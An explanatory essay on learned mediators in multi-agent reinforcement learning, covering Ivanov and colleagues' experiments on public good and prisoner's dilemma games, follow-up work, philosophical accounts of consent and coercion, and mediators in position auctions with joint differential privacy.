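| **No mediator** | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Naive mediator** | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.788 |
| **Constrained mediator** | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

Several of these numbers follow from the rules of the game. If all three agents always contribute, each ends with 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7, units. If one agent never contributes, the holdings of the other two grow by only a sixth per turn and end at 4.7 units each, while the free-rider ends with 15.7. The group's total is then 25.0 units, or 0.145 of the maximum of 173.0, which matches the naive mediator's score at k = 1. If nobody contributes, the group keeps its original 3 units, or 0.017 of the maximum.

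The free-rider in this outcome ends with only 15.7. With the other two still delegating, it would have ended with 57.7 if it had delegated throughout, and with 64.1 if it had delegated for nine turns and stayed out in the tenth. Staying out benefits the free-rider only in the last turn, because doing so earlier slows the growth of the holdings from which it will later benefit.

A likely reason why the agent does not learn this lies in what it observes. Its critic sees only the agent's own holdings and the turn number. Delegating for one turn costs a free-rider a sixth of its holdings and raises each of the other two agents' holdings by twice that amount. This will bring the free-rider larger shares later on, but its critic sees only the loss. (Ivanov and colleagues do not discuss this calculation, which follows from the rules of their game.)

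With k = 10, the agent faces a single choice between payoffs of about 57.7 and 15.7, and even the naive mediator attracts nearly full delegation. The same holds for ten agents, where joining the other nine gives about 59,000 units and free-riding on them gives about 31,800. The constraints then make little difference, and the two mediators score almost the same. Neither gets all ten agents to delegate. A longer window therefore works better here, though an agent must also agree to delegate for longer.

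The constraints matter much more at k = 1, particularly with ten agents, where they raise the score from 0.0 to 0.729. With three agents, the constrained mediator reaches only 0.478. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the cause may be either an inherent limit of turn-by-turn delegation or their simplified multipliers. The multipliers λ_i and μ_j could depend on each agent's observation, but the researchers used one number per agent, which applies the same pressure in every turn even though full cooperation needs a deterrent only in the last one.

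### The prisoner's dilemma with sacrifice

The public good games test the encouragement constraint. To test the incentive-compatibility constraint, Ivanov and colleagues gave the second player in a prisoner's dilemma another action, which gives the first player 5 and itself nothing:

| | Second defects | Second cooperates | Second sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
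| **First cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

Sacrifice has the highest total payoff, 5 compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, so the naive mediator chooses it when both agents delegate. This leaves the second agent with 0. That agent can get 1 by defecting on its own, so it almost never delegated in training (probability 0.002). The first agent delegated with probability 0.607, which had no effect on its payoff because the mediator defected on its behalf and the agent would have defected anyway.

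The mediator could instead pick sacrifice with probability w and mutual cooperation otherwise. The second agent gets 2(1 − w) by delegating and 1 by leaving, so it stays only if w is at most 1/2. Social welfare is 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w, so the best choice is w = 1/2, which gives a welfare of 4.5. This is 0.5 less than a central controller could achieve, because the second agent is free to leave.

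The trained mediator chose mutual cooperation with probability 0.601 and sacrifice with probability 0.398. The agents delegated with probabilities of 0.995 and 0.982, and social welfare was about 4.35. Welfare is slightly below the optimum because the second agent gets a little more than it needs in order to stay.

At the exact optimum, the first agent gets 3.5 and the second gets 1. The second would get the same without a mediator, so the whole gain goes to the first. With the trained mediator, the first agent gets about 3.2 and the second about 1.2 when both delegate. The constraint protects an agent from losing by delegating but doesn't guarantee it a share of the gain, and maximizing total welfare doesn't require one.

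In this game, the naive mediator violates the encouragement constraint as Ivanov and colleagues define it, because the second agent gets 1 outside and 0 inside. They mistakenly write that the constraint always holds in games with two agents, since an outsider has no coalition to exploit, but this rules out only free-riding. The mediator can't lower the second agent's payoff outside, where it still gets 1 if the first agent defects, so it has to raise the payoff inside.

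### Whether the learned behavior is an equilibrium

The behavior that emerges from Ivanov and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium. They claim that it is one "by design", because the agents maximize their own rewards and can deviate if they find it beneficial. But a gradient learner changes its policy in small steps, in the direction its own estimates favor, and may never try the deviation that would help it. Their results for the ten-turn game seem to provide a counterexample, since the score of 0.145 fits an agent that stays out for ten turns when delegating would have nearly quadrupled its final holdings.

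Theory does not guarantee in general that learning will reach an equilibrium either. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that in some games no uncoupled learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player updates without using the other players' payoffs, as the agents here do. *Agentic Markets* (2025) gives examples in which gradient learners spiral away from an equilibrium even when they start close to it. It also proves that gradient learning does not always find a game's only strict equilibrium, in which any player would do worse by changing its strategy alone. Whether learning reaches that equilibrium can depend on where it starts.

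Strictness matters because full delegation with p = 0.75 is not a strict equilibrium, since each agent is indifferent between delegating and staying out. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that an equilibrium that is not strict cannot be both stable and attracting under "follow the regularized leader", a large family of learning rules in which players favor the actions that have done best so far but adjust smoothly. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that strict equilibria do attract such learners with high probability, even when players receive only partial information about their payoffs.

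Free-riding under the naive mediator is a strict equilibrium. Leaving would cut each of the two members' payoffs from 1/3 to 0, and joining would cut the free-rider's from 4/3 to 1. These results suggest that free-riding, which the constraints are meant to prevent, is more stable than the outcome they produce.

The mediator is also close to indifferent at the solution. When two agents have delegated, contributing one more unit gives the coalition 1/3 and the outsider 2/3. If λ_i is negligible, the mediator's weighted reward changes by 1/3 − 2μ/3, so it should always contribute if μ is below 1/2 and never if μ is above 1/2. No fixed weight makes 0.75 its unique best choice. Training has to keep μ near 1/2, and it relies on agents to free-ride when the mediator contributes too often and join when it contributes too rarely. Ivanov and colleagues describe such a process, in which agents correct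 the mediator by trying to exploit it.

However, the negative theorems do not settle whether the learners converge here, because they concern fixed games and particular learning rules. In Ivanov's experiments the mediator learns too, so the payoffs from delegating change during training. The training also includes a small bonus for randomness, which makes each learner shift gradually between two nearly equal options instead of jumping. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies similarly smoothed learning and starts from the fact that uncoupled learners sometimes converge to equilibria in which players randomize. The learned value of 0.774 is evidence that something like this happened here, although policies that keep changing could also produce that average over 10 runs.

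Two simple changes would make the claim easier to defend. A mediator could require delegating to be better than not delegating by some margin, instead of just as good. If it contributed with probability 0.7 on behalf of a two-member coalition, an agent that left a full coalition would get 0.93 instead of 1, so staying would be strictly better. The only drawback is that the members of a two-member coalition would get 0.23 each instead of 0.25. Researchers could also test the result by freezing every trained policy except one agent's, retraining that agent from scratch, and measuring how much it gains. Ivanov and colleagues report no such test.

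### Limits of the experiments

Ivanov and colleagues chose small games with obvious best joint behavior so that they could study incentives separately from the search for a good joint policy. They consider comparisons with other methods redundant because any method that maximizes total reward would easily find full contribution. They leave harder environments and comparisons to later work. The experiments therefore show that a mediator can learn suitable incentives when the goal is easy to find, but not how it compares with other ways of achieving conditional cooperation. The tables give only averages, without the spread between runs.

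Factorized policies also restrict the mediator, because they choose each agent's action independently. The theorem that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible welfare relies on assigning roles by a single lottery, which a factorized mediator cannot do. The restriction does no harm in the one-shot public good game, where an agent's expected payoff depends only on how often each member contributes. In the sacrifice game, Ivanov and colleagues used a joint policy instead.

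In the ten-job example from the third section, the best plan sends one job to the slow machine L and nine to R, for a total wait of 1.1 hours. A mediator that draws separately for each job, with the same probability, will sometimes send several jobs to L and sometimes none. Even with the best probability, about 0.22, the total wait averages 3.25 hours. The mediator could avoid this by always sending the same job to L, but then that job's owner would do better by leaving. Ivanov and colleagues mention existing techniques for sampling joint moves, which they left out to keep the design simple.

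### Extensions since 2025

Later researchers have mostly changed the design, and no independent replication of the experiments seems to have appeared. The closest successor in method is *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025). Its agents have private information, such as a driver's destination. Each agent reports this information once, and a neural network recommends a complete policy to everyone, much as a navigation app suggests routes. The agents then play without the network, so they can ignore its advice.

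Guresti and colleagues train the network to maximize social welfare minus two penalties. The first penalizes what an agent could gain by misreporting its information and then playing as it likes, and the second penalizes what it could gain by not taking part. To estimate these gains, they train additional value networks for agents that deviate. The penalties have fixed weights, which let the designer choose how much welfare to give up for better incentives, whereas Ivanov's multipliers adjust until a constraint holds. If an agent opts out, the network learns policies for the other agents that punish the one that left as much as possible. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that the other agents may have no incentive to carry out the punishment, a problem that does not arise with a mediator that acts for its members.

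Guresti and colleagues also fill some of the gaps in Ivanov's experiments. They compare their system with three methods that maximize total reward, and use standard learning techniques to measure how much agents could still gain by deviating. The games include a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers and two traffic games with ten. In repeated two-player games, the system gave up some welfare, but agents had less to gain by deviating. In the lane-changing game, it usually achieved higher welfare than the methods that maximize only total reward. Guresti and colleagues suspect that simulating deviations led to better exploration, but say this needs further study.

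In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) limit the mediator to choosing which agent leads at each step of a game, while the others respond. The mediator aims to maximize the lowest return among the agents instead of the sum of their returns. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. When two agents take turns leading for four steps, each ends with 6 if both cooperate as leaders and 2 if both defect.

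The mediator tracks each agent's rewards and can reward fair leaders by choosing them again. This stops working at the last step, when there is no future leadership to lose, just as free-riding benefits an agent in the last turn of Ivanov's longer game. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi solve this problem by letting the mediator threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end. They compared the full method with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, elected leaders and two reduced versions of their mediator. The full method reached the fairest possible outcome in the game of chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma, with both two and four agents.

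They also prove that the agents converge to an optimally fair equilibrium. The proof assumes that everyone knows the rules of the game, that leading is always better in the long run, and that in every situation a single action maximizes an agent's chances of leading again. Because the agents cannot opt out of the mediator's choice of leader or the final transfers, the design does not test voluntary delegation.

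Other researchers don't use a trained mediator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies agents that make commitments to one another, and argues that conditional commitments have a drawback because they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Delegating to a Markov mediator avoids that requirement.

In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models write the mediator as a list that names one action for each possible number of delegating players. The mediator plays that action for every player who delegates. The list cannot specify a probability of 0.75. In the public good game with three agents, when two agents delegate, the mediator would have to either contribute for both, which gives the third an incentive to free-ride, or keep back for both. Keeping back would make full delegation a strict equilibrium without any training, but two agents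 who delegated would gain nothing whenever the third did not.

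## What consent to a mediator requires

In the basic mediated game, an agent consents to the mediator by choosing one extra action and refuses by choosing any other. The theorems and training methods require nothing more. But if the agents act for people, their consent is also supposed to justify the mediator in acting on someone's behalf, and choosing the extra action may not be enough to justify that.

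*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent in systems of software agents and the people they serve. The party giving consent must communicate it, act without coercion, be mentally fit and attentive, have true and complete beliefs about the matter, and meet any legal criteria such as age. The party receiving it must not mislead or subjugate the other. The design of a mediator meets some of these criteria but doesn't determine whether the others are met.

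### Keeping one's own moves

An agent that refuses to delegate keeps every action it had in the base game, but those actions may have worse results because the other agents may now move together. A diner who declines McAleer's punishing mediator can still book the same restaurant, but the booking is worth much less if nine of the mediator's members turn up to compete for its two places.

A similar problem arises in political philosophy. John Locke held that a government needs the consent of the people it governs, but he counted merely living in a country as tacit consent. Singh cites Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes the idea of consent empty, since the state then governs people who consent and people who don't in the same way. A mediator does better because it never moves for an agent that hasn't consented, though that agent still has to play in the same game as the coalition.

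Pitkin proposed judging a government by its moral character instead of by who has agreed to it. Judging a mediator the same way means examining its whole plan, including what it does to agents that decline to use it.

### Knowing the plan

Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents know the mediator's plan when they choose, but the agents that Ivanov and colleagues train do not. Their mediator's plan is a neural network that changes throughout training, and the agents' own networks receive no description of it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent's network receives the same constant input every time, so its policy amounts to three probabilities, for cooperating, defecting and delegating. Past rewards raise or lower these probabilities. Such an agent relies on the mediator's track record, and if the plan changed for the worse, the agent would keep delegating until enough bad rewards had accumulated.

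Publishing the plan would be of limited help. Singh describes the doctrine of "notice and choice", which Alan Westin introduced in 1967 and which underlies most website consent forms. A company discloses what it does with people's information and asks them to agree. Critics object that users cannot work out how companies will combine and share their data, and that they accept whatever they are shown because the terms are complex and not negotiable. People would have similar trouble using a mediator's published network parameters to decide whether to consent.

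To consent to a mediator, an agent mainly needs to know what it can expect from delegating and from refusing, given the coalitions likely to form. It does not need to approve each move, because an agent that had to do so would not have delegated anything.

An agent that knows the mediator's full plan can still lose by chance when it delegates. In the public good game with three agents, when two agents join the best constrained mediator's coalition, each gets 1/4 on average. But the mediator draws their moves separately, and with probability 3/16 it contributes for a given member and not for the other. That member then gets −1/3, although it would have had 0 by staying out. An agent has to accept this risk before it knows who else will join.

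### Delegation that nobody can fake

In Ivanov and colleagues' design, the mediator carries out its members' moves centrally, so an agent cannot pretend to delegate. They mention cryptographic techniques, an idea from Monderer and Tennenholtz, as a possible alternative to central execution.

This protects the other members from a dishonest agent. The agent also needs protection against anyone registering a delegation it never made. The definition of a mediator rules this out, but a real system would have to enforce that rule.

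A genuine signal can also be a mistake. Singh contrasts two views of consent. One treats it as a decision in someone's mind, but doesn't explain how a private decision can give anyone permission. The other treats it as an act of communication that gives another party permission, but has trouble with people who signal agreement by accident. In a mediated game, the mediator acts only on the signal. Agents sample their actions from their policies, so an agent that nearly always refuses to delegate will still do so occasionally, and the mediator treats this like any other delegation.

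### How long delegation lasts

Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator ex-post if agents decide at every step (k = 1) whether to delegate to it, interim if each decision covers several steps, and ex-ante if one decision covers the whole game. An agent that declines must play for itself until its next opportunity to delegate.

They show the effect of the window in a two-step prisoner's dilemma. The second step has the same payoffs as the game in the first section. The first step differs only in the payoffs for mutual cooperation, which gives agent A −1 and agent B 4. In both steps, defecting is still dominant for both agents, and mutual cooperation still has the highest total payoff.

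| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent B** | 4 | 2 | 6 |

This experiment used the naive mediator, which cooperates if both agents have delegated and otherwise defects. With k = 1, A has no reason to delegate in step 1, because it would get −1 instead of 0. In training, A delegated in that step with probability 0.013 and B with probability above 0.999. Both delegated in step 2. With k = 2, A has to delegate for both steps or neither, and delegating gets it 1 instead of 0. A then delegated with probability 0.991 and B again with probability above 0.999.

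Ivanov and colleagues conclude that an ex-ante mediator can achieve more, because it has to satisfy each agent only on average. The totals for each agent add something they do not discuss:

| | A's total | B's total | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **k = 1** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **k = 2** | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Lengthening the window from k = 1 to k = 2 raises social welfare but halves A's payoff. With k = 1, A could delegate only for the step that helps it, but with k = 2 it must delegate for both steps or neither. A still delegates because both steps together are better for it than neither. B gains 4 from the longer window. Whoever sets k therefore decides how the agents share the gains, and neither agent consents to that choice. A vote on mediators would not resolve this, since A and B would vote differently.

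In the ten-turn public good game, all the agents did better when they delegated once for the whole game, so a longer window does not always favour one agent over another.

An interim mediator falls between these cases. In a hypothetical four-step game, cooperation pays A −1, 2, −3 and 2, while refusing always pays 0. If A decides at every step, it accepts only at the second and fourth and gets 4. If it decides every two steps, it accepts only for the first pair and gets 1. If it decides once for the whole game, it is indifferent because it gets 0 either way.

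### When a bound agent would want to leave

Ivanov and colleagues tested only one order of the two steps. The following example, which is not from their paper, reverses the steps to show why the timing of losses matters. With cooperation, A now gets 2 in step 1 and −1 in step 2, while B gets 2 and then 4.

At the outset, delegating both steps is more attractive to A in the reversed order. With discount factor γ, delegating both is worth −1 + 2γ in the original order, which is positive only if γ is above 1/2, and 2 − γ in the reversed order, which is always positive.

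After step 1, however, A has collected its 2 and would lose 1 by staying but nothing by leaving, so it would leave if it could. The mediator would then defect for B, and each agent would end with a total of 2. B's payoff of 6 depends on holding A to a decision that no longer benefits A.

Letting A leave after step 1 would do no harm in the original order, because by then A has taken its loss and gets 2 by continuing. An agent in the ten-turn game is tempted to leave, as A is in the reversed order, because it does best by delegating for nine turns and leaving in the last.

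In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar (2024) asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom one has a great deal of power. He considers it too simple to get agreement once and then act. People also need recourse, room to change their minds, and a chance to notice things they could not have foreseen when they agreed.

A's wish to leave in the reversed game is a weak case for such an exit. If A knew the payoffs from the start, nothing unexpected has happened, and one ordinary purpose of promises is to hold people to an agreement after they have received their share of the benefit. The case would be stronger if A's payoff in step 2 turned out to be −4 instead of −1, or if the mediator's plan had changed in the meantime. A rule could allow agents to leave only when events differ materially from what they were told. Ivanov's mediator has no such rule, so its agents can learn from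 a bad experience and refuse in the next game, but they cannot leave the present one before the window ends.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a harm

If a mediator makes delegation worthwhile, an agent gets a lower payoff from refusing than from joining. Comparing these two payoffs therefore cannot show whether someone has artificially lowered the payoff from refusing. Checking for that also requires knowing what the agent would get if there were no mediator.

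In the public good game with three agents and a factor of 2, suppose two agents have delegated and the third is deciding:

| Mediator | Third agent refuses | Third agent delegates | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Constrained** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Punishing** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the constrained mediator, an outsider gets less than it would under the naive mediator but still gains from the coalition's existence. Ivanov's claim that this does not punish outsiders therefore holds if the baseline is having no mediator, although the same paper describes the learned policy as one that "punishes free-riding".

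In this game, the outsider gets 0 without a mediator. It can still guarantee itself at least 0 by keeping its unit, so even the punishing mediator leaves it no worse off. In other games, an agent may get more than its security level without a mediator, and punishment can then leave it worse off than if the mediator did not exist.

The punishing mediator that McAleer and colleagues tested can punish agents who don't delegate by breaking up their matches or crowding the restaurant where they were sure of a table. A diner may delegate to avoid the crowding, but that is more like giving in to a threat than accepting an offer.

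### Threats, offers and baselines

In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) gives the standard case of coerced consent. One person threatens to beat up another unless he pays, and the threatened person agrees. The agreement is not valid unless there is some complication, such as the person making the threat being entitled to the money.

Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" shaped most later work on such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes some action less attractive, and the other refrains from it at least partly for that reason. An ordinary offer has the same structure, since a seller also attaches a consequence to not paying. The encyclopedia's example is "Your money or your life", which a robber could say, but so could a drug company with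 a life-saving treatment. Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, the situation against which the proposal makes someone better or worse off.

Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Nozick used two baselines to distinguish offers from threats, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. The two give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, then promises to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat the slave at all. Nozick's rule is to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

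Nozick's rule has an odd result when applied to free-riding. Suppose an agent has long received 4/3 by staying outside a naive mediator's coalition, and the designer then switches to the constrained mediator. The agent now gets 1 whether it joins or not. Refusing pays 1/3 less than in the expected course of events, but the agent has lost nothing it was entitled to if the baseline is a moral one on which nobody owes it free contributions. The agent prefers the course of events that pays 4/3, so under Nozick's rule it faces a threat. Kiener notes that critics have objected to letting the recipient's preference select the baseline, and this case supports them.

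A university course handout, *Coercion* (2026), presents Harry Frankfurt's alternative, a "subtraction baseline" that, roughly, leaves out the contribution of whoever makes the proposal. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer, because without him they would have no goods from him at any price. On this test, the constrained mediator in the public good game makes no threat, because the free-rider would get 0 without it, but the punishing mediator in the restaurant game does, because the diner would otherwise have a secure table.

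The no-mediator payoff is thus a reasonable default baseline, and a designer can measure it by training the agents without a mediator. But using it assumes that the base game is fair. If some agents can already harm others in the base game, a mediator, like the slave owner, may look generous merely because it offers relief from that harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

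### Offers that leave little choice

Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. As Kiener reports, David Zimmerman held that an offer is coercive if the person making it prevents the other from being in a better situation, for example by blocking other employment while offering a badly paid job. In the two-step game, agent A gets 1 with the longer window (k = 2) and would get 2 with the shorter one (k = 1). A designer who only provides a mediator with k = 2 is just making a less generous offer, but one who also stops anyone else from running a mediator with k = 1 comes closer to Zimmerman's case.

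Joel Feinberg went further, holding that an offer is coercive when the alternative is unacceptable, even if the person making it did nothing to cause that situation. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him.

A game's payoffs are not enough to identify such cases. Adding 100 to all of an agent's payoffs changes neither its best responses nor the game's equilibria. A payoff of 0 for refusing may therefore mean hunger or a slightly smaller profit, and the mediator will treat both alike. In the sacrifice game, the best mediator leaves one agent indifferent between joining and refusing, so whether that agent's joining counts as consent might depend entirely on what its payoff of 1 represents.

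Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified threat is coercive. On what Kiener calls moralised views, a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate, so an employer who tells someone to do their work or be fired does not coerce them. On non-moralised views, a police officer who orders a suspect at gunpoint to drop a weapon uses coercion legitimately. A deterrent against free-riding that everyone agreed was acceptable could likewise count as coercive on a non-moralised view but not on a moralised one.

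A threat can be wrong without invalidating consent. In Kiener's example, a threat to break someone's windows may be too minor to invalidate a contract, partly because the victim may have other ways out or be able to claim compensation later. So if outsiders do worse than they would without a mediator, that is a reason to examine the members' consent more closely, but the consent may still be valid.

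Nozick also held that coercion has to succeed. The punishing mediator in Cleanup left one agent worse off, but on his account it coerced nobody, because no agent learned to delegate to it. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion through changes in the victim's situation. If we focus on the coercer's methods instead, we can criticize the punishing mediator even when its threats fail.

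### The person behind the agent

When an agent acting for a person delegates to a mediator, it passes on decisions that the person had delegated to it. Singh calls the people and organizations that agents serve "principals". An owner who lets a self-driving car choose a route has not obviously agreed that the car may pass that choice to a mediator that sometimes sends it on a longer route to benefit other drivers.

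The owner could settle this in advance by allowing the car to use certain kinds of mediators, for limited periods and up to a maximum delay. The car's delegations would then carry out the owner's decision. Without such permission, the delegations show only that the car's training favored delegating.

Consent may also be needed from people other than an agent's own user. Singh gives the example of a software agent that is about to post a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's consent is not enough, because the post also affects her friends. Singh suggests that, ideally, everyone an action might adversely affect should consent to it. This standard would be very demanding for mediators. A free-rider could object to any mediator that reduced its gains, and a coalition of drivers would need permission from everyone whose road it made busier. A more workable rule might require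 consent only from people who would be better off without the mediator, but who they are again depends on the choice of baseline.

Researchers have made only limited progress in giving software a concept of consent. Apeiron is developing a computational representation of consent for AI agents that work with people, but leaves consent among several parties and over shared resources to future work. A mediator needs this kind of consent because the value of one agent's consent depends on which other agents have consented.

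A designer might also enrol everyone who would benefit without asking them. That would rely on hypothetical consent, the consent people would give if asked. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that such consent can make a moral difference, and he separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is, roughly, having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is living in line with one's own commitments. Automatic enrolment might fit a driver's commitments and still take away the driver's final say over whether to join.

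A comment on *Consent across power differentials* defends something similar for cases where one party is far more intelligent and genuinely cares about the other. It argues that consent assumes people are the best available judges of their own well-being. If they are not, the stronger party might sometimes do what the weaker party would consent to if they understood. A reply to another comment warns that this reasoning leads to paternalism. The argument also has little force for most mediators. Users of a navigation service, for example, know better than the service how much they mind being late, even if it knows more about the traffic.

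### Whether a trained policy can consent

The designer of a learning agent chooses its reward, network and training, and adds "delegate" to its actions. If the designer gave the agent a bonus of 10 each time it delegated, the agent would soon delegate to almost any mediator in these games, and its delegation rate of nearly 100% would reflect only that bonus.

Even without a bonus, an agent's first delegations in training are little evidence of what is good for it, because an untrained policy with two ordinary actions and the option to delegate chooses each about a third of the time. The policy then learns which option is best partly from rewards that the mediator's moves produce, and training adjusts the mediator so that agents will delegate.

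Ivanov and colleagues propose the rate of delegation as a general measure of cooperation. Using it to measure consent runs into the main problem Kumar raises, that a sufficiently powerful party can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting someone's wishes, even without meaning to. For example, a babysitter who can predict what a child will notice and ask for in each setting partly determines the child's choice by choosing the setting.

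Suppose an agent gets 1 by delegating and 0 by refusing. Without the mediator, it might have got 0, in which case the mediator has helped it, or 1, in which case the mediator has only made refusal worse. The agent's rewards for delegating and refusing are the same in both cases, so it learns the same policy. If the mediator is present from the start of training, the agent never experiences the game without it. Kumar lists adaptive preferences, which people form to fit a restricted set of options, among the real cases of this kind of problem.

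One reply is that a mechanism needs only a revealed preference for delegating, meaning one inferred from the agent's choices. On this view, a policy with three probabilities doesn't need to consent, just as a thermostat doesn't need to consent to being set at 20 degrees. A company that sets its agent's reward and deploys the agent has given whatever consent is necessary. The agent's freedom to refuse is still useful because it limits the damage from a bad mediator, as in McAleer's experiments with incorrect predictions.

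This reply is convincing as a way to predict which arrangements will last, and for agents whose owners understand and accept what their agents may agree to. It does not justify an arrangement to people who never gave such permission. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also reveals a preference for losing the money over being shot. Threats and offers both work by making one option better than another, so revealed preference cannot distinguish the robbery from a purchase. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the alternatives came about and what the person would otherwise have had.

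## What the mediator learns and how it can be trusted

A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only who has delegated, because everyone knows the payoffs. A navigation service also needs to know where each driver is going, and a bidding service needs to know what each client would pay. Game theorists call such private information a player's type. When a mediator's plan depends on reported types, an agent may gain by lying to the mediator, and others may learn information from the mediator that the agent wanted to keep private.

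### Bidding on reported values

Search engines auction ad positions on their results pages. Higher positions get more clicks, and each advertiser privately knows what a click is worth to it. In a next-price auction, which Google ran with slight changes, the highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the next bidder gets the second position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. In *Mediators in position auctions*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) designed a mediator that collects advertisers' values and then bids on their behalf.

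Suppose the top position brings 200 clicks and the second 150, and advertisers A, B and C value a click at 10, 6 and 4. (The numbers are my illustration, but the rules are Ashlagi's.) If all three bid their true values, A pays 6 per click and makes 200 × (10 − 6) = 800. Honest bidding is not an equilibrium, because A could bid 5 instead, get the second position at 4 per click, and make 150 × (10 − 4) = 900.

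Truthful bidding would be an equilibrium in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, where each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Without A, B would get 50 more clicks, worth 300 to it, and C would get 150 clicks, worth 600. A therefore pays 900, or 4.5 per click. By the same reasoning, B pays 4 per click.

The mediator can't change the auction's rules, but it can choose bids that lead to the same result. If all three advertisers delegate, it bids 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 4 for C, so the next-price rule charges A 4.5 and B 4. A makes 1,100 and B makes 300. If one advertiser bids for itself, the mediator bids the reported values of the other two. If A did this, it would face bids of 6 and 4 and make at most 900. B would make 300 whether it delegated or bid for itself. Lying doesn't help either, since A would make 900 if its report moved it to the second position,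 and B would make 100 if its report moved it to the top.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that delegating and reporting honestly is an ex post equilibrium in every next-price position auction. This means that if the others delegate and report honestly, no agent gains by doing anything else, whatever the others' types are, so the agents don't need to know how likely each type is.

A mediator could also enter very high bids for its remaining members to deter advertisers from bidding alone, but Ashlagi and colleagues consider such mediators unrealistic. The researchers require that a member who reports honestly never loses money, whatever the others do. The next-price mediator meets this condition because it never bids more than a member's value when the coalition is incomplete. They find that in an auction with several positions where winners pay their own bids, no mediator can both meet this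 condition and reproduce the VCG result, unless the auction breaks ties by time of arrival.

A mechanism that encourages honest reports can still reveal them to competitors. In the example, B pays exactly C's value per click, so B learns what a click is worth to C. The method also depends on having a truthful auction to imitate, which most games lack.

### Mediators that only advise

*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) studies what a much less powerful third party could do in any game with many agents. This third party collects the agents' reported types and privately recommends an action to each agent, but it cannot act for them, make payments or enforce its advice. A later version, *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015), calls it a mediator, although it only advises.

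A strong mediator can verify the type of anyone who uses it, as a hospital can test the blood type of a patient who joins an organ exchange. Agents can lie to a weak mediator about their type. An agent may decline to use either kind of mediator, or use it and then ignore its advice.

An obvious plan is to collect the types, compute an equilibrium of the resulting game and tell each agent its part. Nobody would then gain by ignoring the advice, but someone might gain by withholding their type. Kearns and colleagues show this with a crowd choosing between the beach and the mountains, where p is the share of people who go to the beach:

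| | Goes to the beach | Goes to the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| **Beach lover** | 10p | 5(1 − p) |
| **Mountain lover** | 5p | 10(1 − p) |

Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains, since anyone who went to the other place alone would get almost nothing. Suppose the mediator favors the minority, sending everyone to the beach if more people report preferring the mountains, and to the mountains otherwise. With 51 mountain lovers and 50 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover doesn't use the mediator, the reports are tied and the mediator sends the others to the mountains, where the mountain lover joins them and gets 10.

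In this game, each person's choice of destination has little effect on the others. But the mediator's calculation is so sensitive to each report that leaving one out greatly changes the result.

### Joint differential privacy

Kearns and colleagues solve this by limiting how much one agent's report can affect the advice to the others. They adapt differential privacy, a standard that Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006 for computations on personal data. Ordinary differential privacy requires the whole output to stay almost the same when any one person's report changes. Useful advice can't meet this requirement, because a driver's directions must depend on their destination. *Joint* differential privacy therefore applies the requirement only to the advice that the other agents receive.

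A mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every agent i, any two reports t and t′ that i could make, any reports by the others, and any set B of possible advice to the others,

P(advice to the others is in B, if i reports t) ≤ e^ε × P(advice to the others is in B, if i reports t′) + δ.

Staying out counts as a possible report. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, agent i can raise the probability of any pattern of advice to the others by at most about 10.5%, in relative terms, by changing its report. The beach-and-mountains rule fails completely, because one report can raise the probability of sending the others to the mountains from 0 to 1.

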